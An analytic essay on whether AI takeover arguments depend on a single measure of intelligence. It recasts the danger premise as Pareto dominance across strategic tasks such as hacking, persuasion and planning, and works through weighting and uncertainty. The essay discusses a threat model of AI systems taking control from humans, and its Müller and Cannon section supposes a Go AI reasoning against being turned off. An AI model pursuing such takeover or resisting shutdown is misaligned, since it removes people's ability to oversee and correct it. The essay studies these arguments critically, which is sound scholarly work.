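# Can AI risk arguments do without a single measure of intelligence? Dominance across strategic tasks

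## Why does it matter whether intelligence is a single quantity?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently without control over its own future. The classic argument for taking this possibility seriously relies on the idea of superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond the human one. The mathematician I. J. Good sketched the idea in 1965. Two philosophers later took it up: David Chalmers restated it in 2010, and Nick Bostrom wrote a book about it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014.

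Stripped down, the argument has two premises:

- The growth premise: an AI system more intelligent than humans would be better than humans at building AI, and so would bring about systems far more intelligent still.
- The danger premise: AI systems far more intelligent than humans could take control from them.

If both are true, then building the first system that edges past us is enough to put control at risk. (Whether such a system would want control is a further question, about goals.)

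Both premises depend on the phrase "more intelligent than humans". The phrase "taller than humans" is clear because height is a single quantity, so any two people can be ranked by it. If intelligence is not like that, two things can go wrong. The phrase might mean one thing in the growth premise and something else in the danger premise, in which case the two premises don't jointly support the conclusion. Or it might have no definite meaning when the machine is better than people at some things and worse at others. Critics have raised both objections, and it helps to consider them separately.

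### One phrase, several meanings

Equivocation is the fallacy of changing a word's meaning partway through an argument. Suppose someone argues that the stronger player wins at chess, and that Boris is stronger than Anna because he lifts heavier weights, so Boris will beat Anna at chess. Each premise is fine on its own, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "stronger" means better at chess in the first premise and physically stronger in the second.

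James Fodor accuses Bostrom of this in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018). He finds three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom's book. On page 22 it is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can. On pages 70 and 76 it is a measurable quantity along a single dimension, something like IQ. On page 107 it is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

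Bostrom's growth premise switches between two senses of intelligence. He first treats it as a broad range of abilities, reasoning that building AI is one of the human cognitive abilities, so a machine that exceeds us at those abilities will exceed us at building AI. He then writes a differential equation in which the machine's intelligence grows at a rate that depends on its current level, which requires intelligence to be a single variable. Fodor thinks Bostrom cannot have both. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, there may be no one thing to increase, but if it is a single quantity, a machine could have plenty of it and still be useless at designing AI.

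Bostrom supports the danger premise with a list of six "cognitive superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Only the broad sense of intelligence makes it reasonable to expect a machine to have all six, since skill at planning does not by itself make anyone good at chemistry or deception. Bostrom also defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Fodor argues that this defence needs the narrow third sense, because a machine that could do everything humans do, including moral reflection, would be unlikely to stay content with making paperclips.

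Fodor rates how plausible each outcome is under each sense:

| Sense of "intelligence" | Rapid self-improvement | All six superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad range of abilities | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| Single quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

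The objection is that no row is rated "likely" all the way across, but Fodor himself calls the ratings vague and subjective. The one that matters most for growth is the "highly unlikely" in the top left corner, and his text supports only a weaker claim. He shows that with many separate abilities it is *not clear* that self-improvement would run away, because a designer might have to raise each ability separately and keep them in balance. A commenter under the essay made the obvious reply that the single quantity is a red herring, since an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

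*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) makes a related charge but divides the argument differently. The first premise in its reconstruction, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, which combines growth and danger in one premise. The second premise is the orthogonality thesis. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, defends the risk argument in a reply, but grants that this reconstruction captures an important aspect of how many researchers in the field think (Häggström, 2021).

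Müller and Cannon read the singularity claim as being about *general* intelligence, a greater degree of the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to ends that someone else has fixed. Müller and Cannon accept each premise in its own sense but deny that the two form a valid argument.

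Müller and Cannon's best illustration is an imagined, massively improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. To be dangerous, it must be able to arrive at thoughts such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off." An ordinary Go program cannot, because it knows nothing outside the board. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a program that can think this from also thinking "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." Any line between the two thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

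This argument has a gap, because having a thought doesn't guarantee acting on it. Müller and Cannon see this, and answer that anyone who assumes moral insight without moral motivation needs to argue for it, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis anyway. That is fair, but someone worried about AI can give up the thesis as long as the reasons for worry remain. Moral insight without moral motivation is also not unusual among humans. The same commenter on Fodor's essay pointed out that people with a deep grasp of literature and a talent for moral philosophy have held monstrous aims.

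This second gap is between ability and goals, whereas Fodor's first complaint concerns the gap between growth and danger. No account of ability, however careful, can establish what a machine would aim at. But a better account can avoid using one notion of intelligence for two purposes. Müller and Cannon doubt that any one notion is both general enough to make a machine dangerous and instrumental enough to keep it from reflecting on its goals. If the danger premise simply lists what the machine can do, no notion of intelligence has to meet both requirements. Whether a machine with those abilities would revise its goals is then a question about such machines, which the meaning of a word can't settle. Müller and Cannon leave room for this, since they allow that there may be another argument for the same conclusion that they have not considered.

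### The assumption of a single scale

The other complaint is about ranking agents by intelligence. Vincent Müller, the same philosopher, put it most sharply in the original 2020 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He objected that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appear to treat intelligence as having one dimension and to assume that all intelligent agents stand in a total order, meaning that of any two agents, one is at least as intelligent as the other. He added that neither author discusses intelligence at any length.

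Müller has since rewritten the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and its section on superintelligence no longer says that Bostrom needs a total order. In the current version, from early 2026, Müller still finds "obvious weaknesses" in Kurzweil's treatment of intelligence as processing power. He also mentions the charge that the risk argument relies on two notions of intelligence, one with moral cognition and one without.

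The complaint that AI risk arguments treat intelligence as a single quantity is partly right. A differential equation for intelligence does treat it as one number, and so does talk of "levels" of intelligence. Bostrom's statement of the orthogonality thesis also has intelligence as an axis. But in a passage that Müller and Cannon quote, he defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

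You can apply that definition without adding up results into a single number. You compare the machine with humans in each domain and check whether it is well ahead in nearly all of them. In logical terms, the definition *quantifies over* domains, meaning that it has the form "for virtually every domain, such-and-such holds". An agent that excels in half the domains and fails in the rest is not a superintelligence on this definition, and nobody has to decide whether it is more or less intelligent than a person. Fodor classes this passage under his first, many-sided sense.

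The definition remains in use. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, takes up the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between superintelligent systems, which exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, and "savant" systems, which are far above us in restricted applications and far below us elsewhere. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, there would have to be an answer to whether a savant system is more intelligent than a human, but we can describe the system completely, domain by domain, without answering that question.

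Bostrom's treatment of danger also leaves room for thinking of intelligence as more than a single quantity. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of his sixth chapter, begins by observing that AI agents "might have very different skill profiles". The single scale therefore matters mainly in his account of growth, and a critic who rejects it would need to explain why that objection applies to the whole argument.

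### The reply

If the definition can do without a scale, perhaps the argument can too. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent proponents of the risk argument, say it can in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, they answer that it does, though the skills overlap substantially. They don't think anyone needs to assign precise intelligence levels to ChatGPT, a human and a fruit fly. In their view, it is enough that AIs are getting better at an ever-wider range of skills and will eventually "surpass humans on skills of immense practical importance."

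They argue for this with an example of two siblings. One is better at composing classical music and the other at writing novels, and there is no obvious way to judge which is smarter. But if one sibling were better at one thing and the other at two thousand, they say, it would be a little silly to insist that the two are equal.

The example is weaker than the claim it is meant to support. The count of two thousand against one depends on how finely skills are divided. If "writing novels" is split into dialogue, plot, pacing and so on, the novelist's tally goes up even though she has learned nothing. A long list of victories also doesn't show whether the one remaining skill would decide a conflict. The phrase about immense practical importance avoids both problems if we read it strictly, to mean that the AI is better than humans at *every* skill that matters for gaining and keeping power. What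 it can't do elsewhere is then irrelevant. Read this way, the reply is a claim of dominance, which roughly means being ahead on every item of a list. Yudkowsky and Soares do not put it that strictly, but the strict version is the one worth testing because it leaves the least to argue about once the list is fixed.

To test it we need four terms. A *task* is a kind of work at which one can do better or worse, such as finding flaws in software or talking someone into a purchase. A *capability* is how well a system performs a given kind of task under stated conditions of time, tools and cost. The conditions matter, because a system that finds a flaw in an hour for ten dollars and one that needs a month and a million are not equally capable. A *capability profile* is the list of a system's capabilities, one entry per task. With n tasks, and cᵢ(A) for the capability of system A on task i, the profile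 of A is

c(A) = (c₁(A), c₂(A), …, cₙ(A)).

A *scalar measure* turns each profile into one number, so any two systems can be ranked. Averages and IQ scores are both scalar measures.

A scalar measure of intelligence is easy to make, but the ranking it gives can depend on how someone chose to weight the tasks. For example, system A might score 9 out of 10 in programming and 2 in persuasion, while system B scores 5 in both. A plain average puts A ahead, 5.5 to 5, but if persuasion counts three times as much as programming, B leads, 5 to 3.75. A system C that scores 9 in programming and 6 in persuasion beats B on both tasks, so it ranks above B under any positive weights. That comparison doesn't require choosing weights or deciding what intelligence is.

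These terms let us state the two premises without the word "intelligent". The growth premise becomes the claim that AI systems that outperform humans at the tasks involved in improving AI will bring about far more capable ones. The danger premise becomes the claim that AI systems that outperform humans at every strategically relevant task could take control from them. A task is strategically relevant if superior performance at it helps an agent gain or keep power over what happens in the world. Fodor's first complaint is then much weaker, because the meaning of each premise is explicit and we can ask directly whether both premises are about the same systems.

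None of this makes the premises true, and it creates work that the vaguer wording let everyone skip. For one thing, whether an AI is "better than humans at every strategic task" has no definite answer until someone specifies which tasks count, how finely to divide them, and which humans to compare it with, since the average adult and the best team of experts set very different standards.

Both premises then have to hold when restated without a single measure of intelligence. The danger premise looks easier to restate, because power plausibly does depend on being good at particular things. The growth premise is harder, because "far more capable" seems to describe a distance, and distances usually require a scale, which the reply was supposed to avoid.

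The condition also has to be one that real systems could meet. Requiring AI to outperform humans at every strategic task makes the claim clear, but the condition fails if humans stay ahead at even one, and a savant system would leave them ahead at many.

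## What does it mean for one set of abilities to dominate another?

Outside AI, being better on every item of a list is an old idea that economists and engineers call Pareto dominance, after the Italian economist and engineer Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). They use it to compare options that differ in several respects. Emmerich and Deutz (2024), in *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, introduce it with a buyer who wants a cheap, fast car. A BMW that costs 50,000 euros and reaches 210 km/h dominates a Lincoln limousine that costs 60,000 euros and reaches 130 km/h. The BMW is faster but more expensive than a VW Beetle that costs 3,000 euros and reaches 120 km/h, so neither dominates the other. The buyer may still prefer one of them, but that depends on how much the buyer would pay for extra speed, which the prices and top speeds don't show.

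Capability profiles work the same way. With cᵢ(A) again standing for system A's score on task i, and higher scores being better:

- A *weakly dominates* B if cᵢ(A) ≥ cᵢ(B) for every task i. A is nowhere worse.
- A *dominates* B if A weakly dominates B and cⱼ(A) > cⱼ(B) for at least one task j. A is nowhere worse and somewhere better.
- A *strictly dominates* B if cᵢ(A) > cᵢ(B) for every task i. A is better everywhere.
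- A and B are *incomparable* if cᵢ(A) > cᵢ(B) for some task i and cⱼ(B) > cⱼ(A) for some other task j. Each is better somewhere.

The claim that an AI system outperforms humans on every strategic task is a claim of strict dominance. (Usage varies. Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, note that some writers say "strict" for plain dominance.)

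Weak dominance is a *partial order* on profiles because every profile weakly dominates itself, two profiles that weakly dominate each other are identical, and if A weakly dominates B and B weakly dominates C, then A weakly dominates C. A *total order* also ranks every pair of profiles. Müller accused Bostrom and Kurzweil of assuming that every pair can be ranked, but a claim that one profile dominates another does not require that assumption.

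An example with four tasks and invented scores will serve for the rest of the discussion:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Research | Long-range planning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| System B | 99 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 81 |

System A strictly dominates the humans. System B has a higher average than A but doesn't dominate the humans, because it scores 40 in planning and the humans score 50. A and B are incomparable, since B leads on three tasks and A leads on planning. So dominance ranks only one of the three pairs, A above humans.

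Two sets of abilities can be incomparable without being about equal. Suppose a new version of B scores 99.5 in hacking and the same as before elsewhere. It dominates the old version but is still incomparable with humans, because its planning hasn't improved. If incomparable meant equal, both versions of B would be equal to humans and therefore to each other, which they aren't. So Yudkowsky and Soares were right that it would be silly to call their two siblings equal, but it doesn't follow that the sibling with two thousand skills ranks higher in the dominance order.

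### Only the order within each task matters

Dominance is attractive mainly because it requires so little measurement. Suppose someone re-marks the planning test out of 300 instead of 100, so that every planning score triples. Humans now have 150, A has 180 and B has 120. B used to have the higher average, but now A leads by 105 to 101, even though none of the systems has changed. The dominance verdicts don't change, because 180 is above 150 just as 60 was above 50.

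This holds for any rescaling that keeps the order, including uneven ones such as taking logarithms. A rescaling of task i replaces each score x with φᵢ(x), where φᵢ is a strictly increasing function, so x > y exactly when φᵢ(x) > φᵢ(y). Dominance depends only on such comparisons, one per task, so rescaling doesn't change it, even if every task has a different φᵢ. Dominance needs no common unit or weights because it never compares a hacking score with a persuasion score.

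Strategic tasks probably don't share a type of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, raise this problem for concepts such as democracy and biodiversity, which depend on several dimensions. Some quantities, like mass, have a *ratio* scale, so one thing can be twice as heavy as another. Celsius temperature has only an *interval* scale, where differences are meaningful but "twice as hot" is not. An *ordinal* scale gives only a ranking. The time it takes to break into a computer network has a ratio scale, but the quality of a research plan may have only an ordinal one, if experts can say only which of two plans is better. It is hard to combine such different measures into one overall ranking, but checking for dominance is not hard, because each measure gives at least a ranking on its own task.

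Hedden and Nebel consider ranking things by dominance alone, but put the idea aside because they lean towards the view that a comparative such as "more democratic" ranks every pair. That would be a good objection to defining "more intelligent" as dominance, but the premises of the dominance reply don't use the phrase. Hedden and Nebel also find it compelling that whatever is ahead on every dimension is ahead overall. If they are right, even a critic who believes in a complete ranking of intelligence has to put A above the humans, provided the four tasks are the dimensions of intelligence.

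Dominance still requires ranking the systems on each task, and sometimes that isn't possible. Suppose one system finds a software flaw in an hour for ten thousand dollars, and another needs a week but only a hundred dollars. Neither is simply better at finding flaws. If time and money both matter, we have to list "finding flaws quickly" and "finding flaws cheaply" as separate tasks.

### Better, but not by how much

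Ranking scores within each task doesn't show how far apart they are. On an ordinal scale, as Hedden and Nebel put it, things can be better or worse "but not by more or less". In the example, A's lead over humans looks four times as large in hacking (40 points) as in planning (10 points). But we can rescale the planning scores without changing their order, keeping 50 where it is and moving 60 up to 99, which makes the planning lead larger than the hacking lead. If only the order is meaningful, neither set of scores is more accurate than the other.

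So an order alone cannot express the difference between "better" and "far better". A system that scores 51 on all four tasks strictly dominates the humans, and so does one that scores 99 on all four. This is awkward for the danger premise, because it is much easier to believe that humans would lose control to the second system than to the first, especially as humans start out with the power stations and the armies. Anyone who uses dominance as the premise has to either defend it for even the narrowest lead or add information that the order doesn't contain.

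We can get some of that information without going back to a single scale of intelligence. One way is to use natural units where a task has them. "Finds flaws ten times as fast" is meaningful without any comparison between speed at finding flaws and skill at persuasion. Landmarks also help, and they require only an ordering. If a professional negotiator is better than the average adult, and the best negotiator alive is better than the professional, then a system that beats the best negotiator is further above the average adult than the professional is. But there are no human landmarks above the best human, which is where arguments about superintelligence begin.

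### Longer lists make dominance rarer

The price of asking so little of the measurements is that many pairs go unranked, and the more tasks there are, the more pairs this affects. Emmerich and Deutz point out that two incomparable options stay incomparable when someone adds a criterion, because each keeps the respect in which it was already better. A verdict of dominance has no such protection. Their Lincoln is eight metres long and the BMW three and a half, so for a buyer who also wants a long car, the BMW no longer dominates. (Exact ties are the exception, since an extra task can separate two profiles that were identical.)

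A simple calculation can illustrate how fast this happens, though it isn't an estimate for any real system. Suppose we compare two systems, P and Q, on ten tasks, ignoring ties. Both come from the same population, so neither has a general advantage. What is the chance that P beats Q on all ten?

If scores on different tasks are independent, P has a one-half chance of being ahead on each, and the answer is

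(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024.

Allmendinger and colleagues use the same reasoning to find the chance that *either* option dominates the other, which is twice as large, or 1/512 for ten tasks.

Independence is an extreme assumption, though. Among people, at least, someone good at one mental task tends to be good at others. So suppose instead that scores on each task are normally distributed with variance 1, and that scores on any two tasks have a correlation of one half. The chance then rises to 1/11.

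1. Let Dᵢ = Pᵢ − Qᵢ be P's lead on task i. Each lead has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The covariance of any two leads is ½ + ½ = 1, so their correlation is 1/2, the same as for the scores. (*The Pareto Secretary Problem* (2026), a paper on choosing among candidates with several qualities, relies on this fact too.)
2. Now take eleven independent standard normal variables, G₀, G₁, …, G₁₀, and form the ten differences Gᵢ − G₀. Each has mean 0 and variance 2, and any two have covariance 1, because they share G₀. Means, variances and covariances completely determine jointly normal variables, so these ten differences behave exactly like P's ten leads.
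3. All ten differences are positive precisely when G₀ is the smallest of the eleven draws. By symmetry, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1/11.

A formula in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) confirms the result. For n normal variables with mean 0 and equal correlation ρ, the chance that all are positive is the average of Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))ⁿ, where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. At ρ = 1/2 the square root equals 1, so the chance is the average of Φ(Z)ⁿ. Since Φ(Z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is 1/(n + 1).

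| Number of tasks | Chance that P beats Q on all, independent scores | Same, correlation ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/21 |

If scores are independent, each new task halves the chance of dominance. With a correlation of one half, halving the chance takes about twice as many tasks. For other positive correlations, Pinasco and colleagues show that on long lists the chance shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(1−1/ρ), apart from slowly changing factors. At a correlation of 0.8, halving the chance takes about sixteen times as many tasks, whereas at 0.25, doubling the list cuts the chance to about an eighth. Higher correlations make dominance more likely even when the correlations are not all equal. This follows from Slepian's inequality, a standard result that *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian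 Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) applies to a problem about networks. It implies that raising the correlations between normal variables, with their variances fixed, raises the chance that all of them are positive. The chance of dominance therefore depends a good deal on how strongly AI capabilities are correlated, which is a question for evidence.

In large collections, adding objectives can leave very few candidates dominated. Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial optimisation problems and counted the candidate solutions that no other candidate dominated. These made up fewer than 5% of the candidates with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty, at which point dominance could rule out almost none of them.

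Dominance can fail to rank AI models even when there are only three criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on ranking models by several criteria, looked at results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It counts 760 cases in which three models were each the sole best on a different one of three measures, which included accuracy and running time. Dominance cannot rank any two of the three models in such a case, because each beats the other on at least one measure.

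The risk argument is about AI systems that have a head start over humans, not about two random draws from one population. Even so, a system that is likely to be ahead on each task may be unlikely to be ahead on all of them. If it has a 90% chance of being ahead on each of ten tasks, independently, its chance of being ahead on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% per task, it is about 90%. Developers can also find the task a system is worst at and work on it, which a model of random draws leaves out.

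### Splitting and merging tasks

The calculation assumed a fixed list of ten tasks, but tasks have no natural boundaries. System A scored 60 in long-range planning. Suppose this is the average of 85 for plans that cover days and 35 for plans that cover years, while humans score 50 on both. If we count these as two separate tasks, A is behind on one of the five tasks on the new list, so it no longer dominates the humans even though A itself hasn't changed.

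Splitting tasks into finer ones can end a system's dominance but can't create it, again leaving aside exact ties. A system that is ahead on every fine-grained task is also ahead on any average of them, so dominance on the fine list carries over to the coarse list. Dominance on the coarse list may not carry over to the fine one, because a system can be ahead on average while behind on some of the tasks.

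Merging tasks can therefore create dominance. Suppose we combine research and planning into "strategy" and score it as the average of the two. System B gets (90 + 40)/2 = 65, and with 99 in hacking and 95 in persuasion it now strictly dominates the humans. System A also gets 65 for strategy, so B dominates A as well, though not strictly, because they tie on that task. If we merge all the tasks into one, we have a single measure of intelligence. The scores are then the overall averages, 50, 75 and 81, and every pair can be ranked.

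This weakens the claim that dominance needs no weights. It needs none *between* the tasks on the list, but a coarse task such as planning already has weights inside it. A's planning score was 60 only because plans for days and plans for years counted equally. If plans for years count three times as much, the score is (85 + 3 × 35)/4 = 47.5, and A falls below the humans on planning, even with the original list of four tasks. Rescaling one of the two halves before averaging can have the same effect. Getting the full benefit of a bare ordering requires tasks narrow enough that their scores don't hide a trade-off.

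Dividing the tasks as finely as possible doesn't work either. If every entry is a single question or a single negotiation, the list will nearly always contain one that some human handled better, if only by luck. Even a system that was plainly far more capable than us would then almost never count as dominating humanity, so we couldn't use dominance to judge whether a system is dangerous.

The purpose of the list suggests that a split is worth making if humans could use the part at which they are ahead. Order theory alone can't tell us where to stop splitting. Suppose humans are better than A at planning over years. If a conflict with A would be over within weeks, that advantage would help them little. If control instead depends on slow work, such as building factories and keeping alliances together, the advantage matters, and the single score of 60 hid it. People can reasonably disagree about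 which of these better describes how a conflict would go.

It also helps to settle the list of tasks before looking at the scores. Otherwise someone who believes in the danger can merge tasks until the machine is ahead on all of them, and a sceptic can split tasks until there is at least one where it isn't ahead.

Dominance at least depends less on how tasks are divided than does the tally of skills in the example of the two siblings, which any finer division could change. Dividing a task affects dominance only if it reveals a part where the order is reversed.

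### When the scores are uncertain

Real scores are estimates from a limited number of trials, and a claim that a system is ahead on every task can be much less certain than the claim about any one task. Suppose that for each of ten tasks the evidence makes it 95% probable that a system is truly ahead of humans. If the errors are independent, the probability that the system is ahead on all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not independent, it can be anywhere from 50%, when no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, when all ten always do. To be 95% sure of dominance regardless of how the errors are related, one needs to be 99.5% sure that the system is ahead on each task.

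Significance tests, which limit how often chance alone produces a positive result, work differently. An evaluator might declare dominance only when all ten tasks pass a test that gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. If humans are ahead at planning, a wrong declaration requires a false positive on planning, so it too happens at most 5% of the time. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, and the tests are independent, all ten will detect one only about 11% of the time. The evaluator would therefore miss most cases of real dominance, which seems a worse error than a false alarm if the worry is losing control.

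Errors matter most when competitors are close together or near the top of a test. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) split AI models' saved answers to competition mathematics questions in half and picked out pairs in which both models scored at least 95% on one half and differed by a single correct answer. On the other half, the order held in 24 of 32 comparisons and reversed in eight. The pairs were chosen because they were close, so one in four is not a typical error rate. But if ten independent comparisons were each this likely to reverse, a repeat would reproduce all ten results only about 6% of the time. When the best performers score nearly full marks, a test also has little room left to show that one is better, so harder questions may be more useful than more trials.

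Noise can also hide dominance. If a system is truly ahead on all ten tasks, but each comparison independently has a 5% chance of wrongly showing humans ahead, about 40% of evaluations will show humans ahead on at least one task. A single narrow human win on a long list of tasks is therefore weak evidence against dominance until someone repeats the measurement.

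## Can systems with mixed strengths and weaknesses still be ranked?

System B is far ahead of humans in hacking, persuasion and research but ten points behind in long-range planning, so neither dominates the other. Refusing to rank B higher for that reason can seem pedantic, because a system so far ahead on three tasks out of four seems more capable than we are in any sense that matters. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to the same intuition in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with an example of two siblings, one better at a single thing and the other at two thousand.

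### Counting tasks

The sibling comparison uses majority rule, which ranks X above Y if X is ahead on more tasks than Y is. It isn't a case of dominance, because the first sibling is still the better composer. Like dominance, majority rule needs only the order within each task, but it ranks B above the humans, by three tasks to one, which dominance does not.

As with the siblings' skills, the tally depends on how finely we divide the tasks. Suppose we split long-range planning into four tasks, planning over one, five, ten and fifty years, and humans are ahead on all four. Humans now lead by four tasks to three, though we have learned nothing new, since they were already ahead on planning.

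Majority rule can also go in circles. Take three systems and three tasks:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Q | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| R | 50 | 70 | 90 |

Suppose one system counts as more capable than another if it does better on most tasks. With three tasks, system P could beat Q on two, Q could beat R on two, and R could beat P on two. None of the three would then be the most capable.

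In fairness to Yudkowsky and Soares, circles are much harder to produce when each win is by two thousand tasks to one than when it is by a bare majority. Scores on a single task can't go round in a circle, so for every task, the circle must include at least one link where the winner isn't ahead on that task. If every link has only one such task and there are 2,001 tasks, the circle needs at least 2,001 systems. Still, "ahead on all but one" weakens as comparisons are chained together. If each of ten successive versions of a system improves on its predecessor on all but one task, and that task is different each time, the last version could be behind the original on ten tasks.

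A deeper problem is that counting gives every task the same importance. *Multidimensional Adjectives* (D'Ambrosio and Hedden, 2023) examines words such as "healthy", "athletic" and "intelligent", which depend on several underlying dimensions. It cites Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule that uses only the order on each dimension, works for every possible set of scores, treats all objects alike, treats all dimensions alike, and lets any improvement break a tie. Fairness requires treating voters alike in an election, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden point out that nobody owes fairness to dimensions, and some may matter more than others.

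They also criticise a different way of counting, which the linguist Galit Sassoon proposed for the word "intelligent". It sets a threshold on each dimension and counts how many of them an individual reaches. If the threshold is 55, a system that scores 60 on all four of our tasks ties with one that scores 99 on all four. Anyone who measures AI progress by the number of tests on which AI has passed the human level is using the same method, and also ignores how far above that level it scores.

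### Can any set of weights be right?

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that weighting tasks by importance cannot produce a proper measure of general intelligence. They imagine a careful attempt, "Model X", which divides cognition into types of task, weights each type, scores a system on all of them, and combines the scores. The formula need not be a simple average, and could give a low total to a system that fails badly at something important, however well it does elsewhere. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

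The argument is convincing against the number 3.56, but it has less bearing on rankings. Two models can differ on every score and still put the systems in the same order. System A, for example, stays ahead of the humans under any positive weights because it dominates them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves rank systems without choosing a metric when they write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrow compared with us "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They conclude that we should avoid judging which kind of entity is "actually smarter and by how much". That seems right for many pairs. But a rival weighting defeats a particular comparison only if it reverses the ranking, and we have to check that case by case.

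Their objection to the list of tasks is harder to answer. They hold that weights can't be assigned without a definitive way to divide up goals and environments, and that nobody has one. This looks like a serious obstacle to measuring intelligence in general. A risk argument has a narrower purpose, which gives it some basis for choosing a list.

### Ranking by agreement

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen faced a similar problem in measuring how well people live. In *The Standard of Living*, his 1985 Tanner Lectures, he observes that once we settle what matters, we can rank some ways of life above others by dominance, even before deciding how much each thing matters. He calls this ranking the "dominance partial ordering".

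His intersection approach goes further. We take all the rankings we consider reasonable and keep only the comparisons on which they agree. Hedden and Nebel mention these "intersection quasiorderings" as an example of rankings that leave some pairs unranked. For capability profiles, let W be the set of weightings that we are prepared to admit, where the weights w₁, …, wₙ in each add up to 1. Then X ranks above Y if and only if

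w₁c₁(X) + … + wₙcₙ(X) > w₁c₁(Y) + … + wₙcₙ(Y) for every weighting in W.

If W contains only one weighting, we have a scalar measure. If it contains every possible weighting, including those that put all the weight on one task, we can rank only pairs in which one system strictly dominates the other. Between these extremes, the more weightings we can rule out, the more pairs we can rank.

Suppose we decide that each of our four tasks must carry at least some minimum share f of the weight. B leads the humans by 49 in hacking, 45 in persuasion and 40 in research, and trails by 10 in planning. The weighting least favourable to B gives the first three tasks their minimum and puts the rest, 1 − 3f, on planning. B's lead is then

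49f + 45f + 40f − 10(1 − 3f) = 164f − 10.

With a minimum of 10% this comes to +6.4, so B ranks above the humans under every weighting we allow. With a minimum of 5% it comes to −1.8, so B falls behind the humans under at least one allowed weighting but is far ahead under others, and the two are unranked. The same calculation for B against system A, which scored 90, 80, 70 and 60, gives 104f − 20.

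| Minimum weight per task | Largest possible weight on planning | B's worst-case lead over humans | B's worst-case lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | −1.8 | −14.8 |
| 10% | 70% | +6.4 | −9.6 |
| 20% | 40% | +22.8 | +0.8 |
| 25% (equal weights) | 25% | +31 | +6 |

The minimum matters mainly because it limits how much weight planning can have. With these scores, the humans can match B only if planning carries at least 80% of the total weight. Whether planning deserves that much is a much better question to argue about than what the correct weights are. Most people would probably say that no single task deserves 80%, although someone who thinks a conflict would depend almost entirely on long-range planning could disagree. But reasonable people will disagree about whether A or B ranks higher unless they keep the weights close to equal.

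The result still depends on how the list divides tasks. Suppose we keep the minimum weight at 5% but split hacking into two tasks, finding flaws and exploiting them, with B 49 points ahead on both. Hacking as a whole then gets at least 10% and planning at most 80%, so B's worst-case lead goes from −1.8 to about +1.2, even though B's abilities haven't changed. To prevent this, we'd have to set a minimum for each whole area of ability and divide it among the tasks in that area.

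### The return of the common unit

Weighted sums also need a common unit, which dominance did not. Re-marking the planning test out of 300 made no difference to dominance, but it turns the humans' 10-point lead in planning into 30 points. With a minimum weight of 10%, B's worst-case lead then falls from +6.4 to 13.4 − 21 = −7.6, and B can no longer be ranked against the humans. "10% of the weight" has no meaning until we say how many points of hacking are worth one point of planning.

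If planning scores show only who plans better, and not by how much, some equally valid rescalings make the human lead in planning large enough to outweigh all other differences. If we accept only rankings that hold under every such rescaling and every weighting of the tasks, we can rank one system above another only when it dominates, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

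There is a way round this for some tasks. Where every task has a ratio scale, with a meaningful zero, we can multiply instead of adding: raise each score to the power of its weight and take the product. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss this form, which economists know as Cobb-Douglas, for words like "large". Tripling all the planning scores then multiplies both totals by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. If we treat the invented scores as ratio-scale quantities, B's worst case with a minimum weight of 10% is

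1.98^0.1 × 1.9^0.1 × 1.8^0.1 × 0.8^0.7 ≈ 1.04

times the human total, so B still comes out ahead, though only just. Speeds and costs can be treated this way. The quality of a research plan probably can't.

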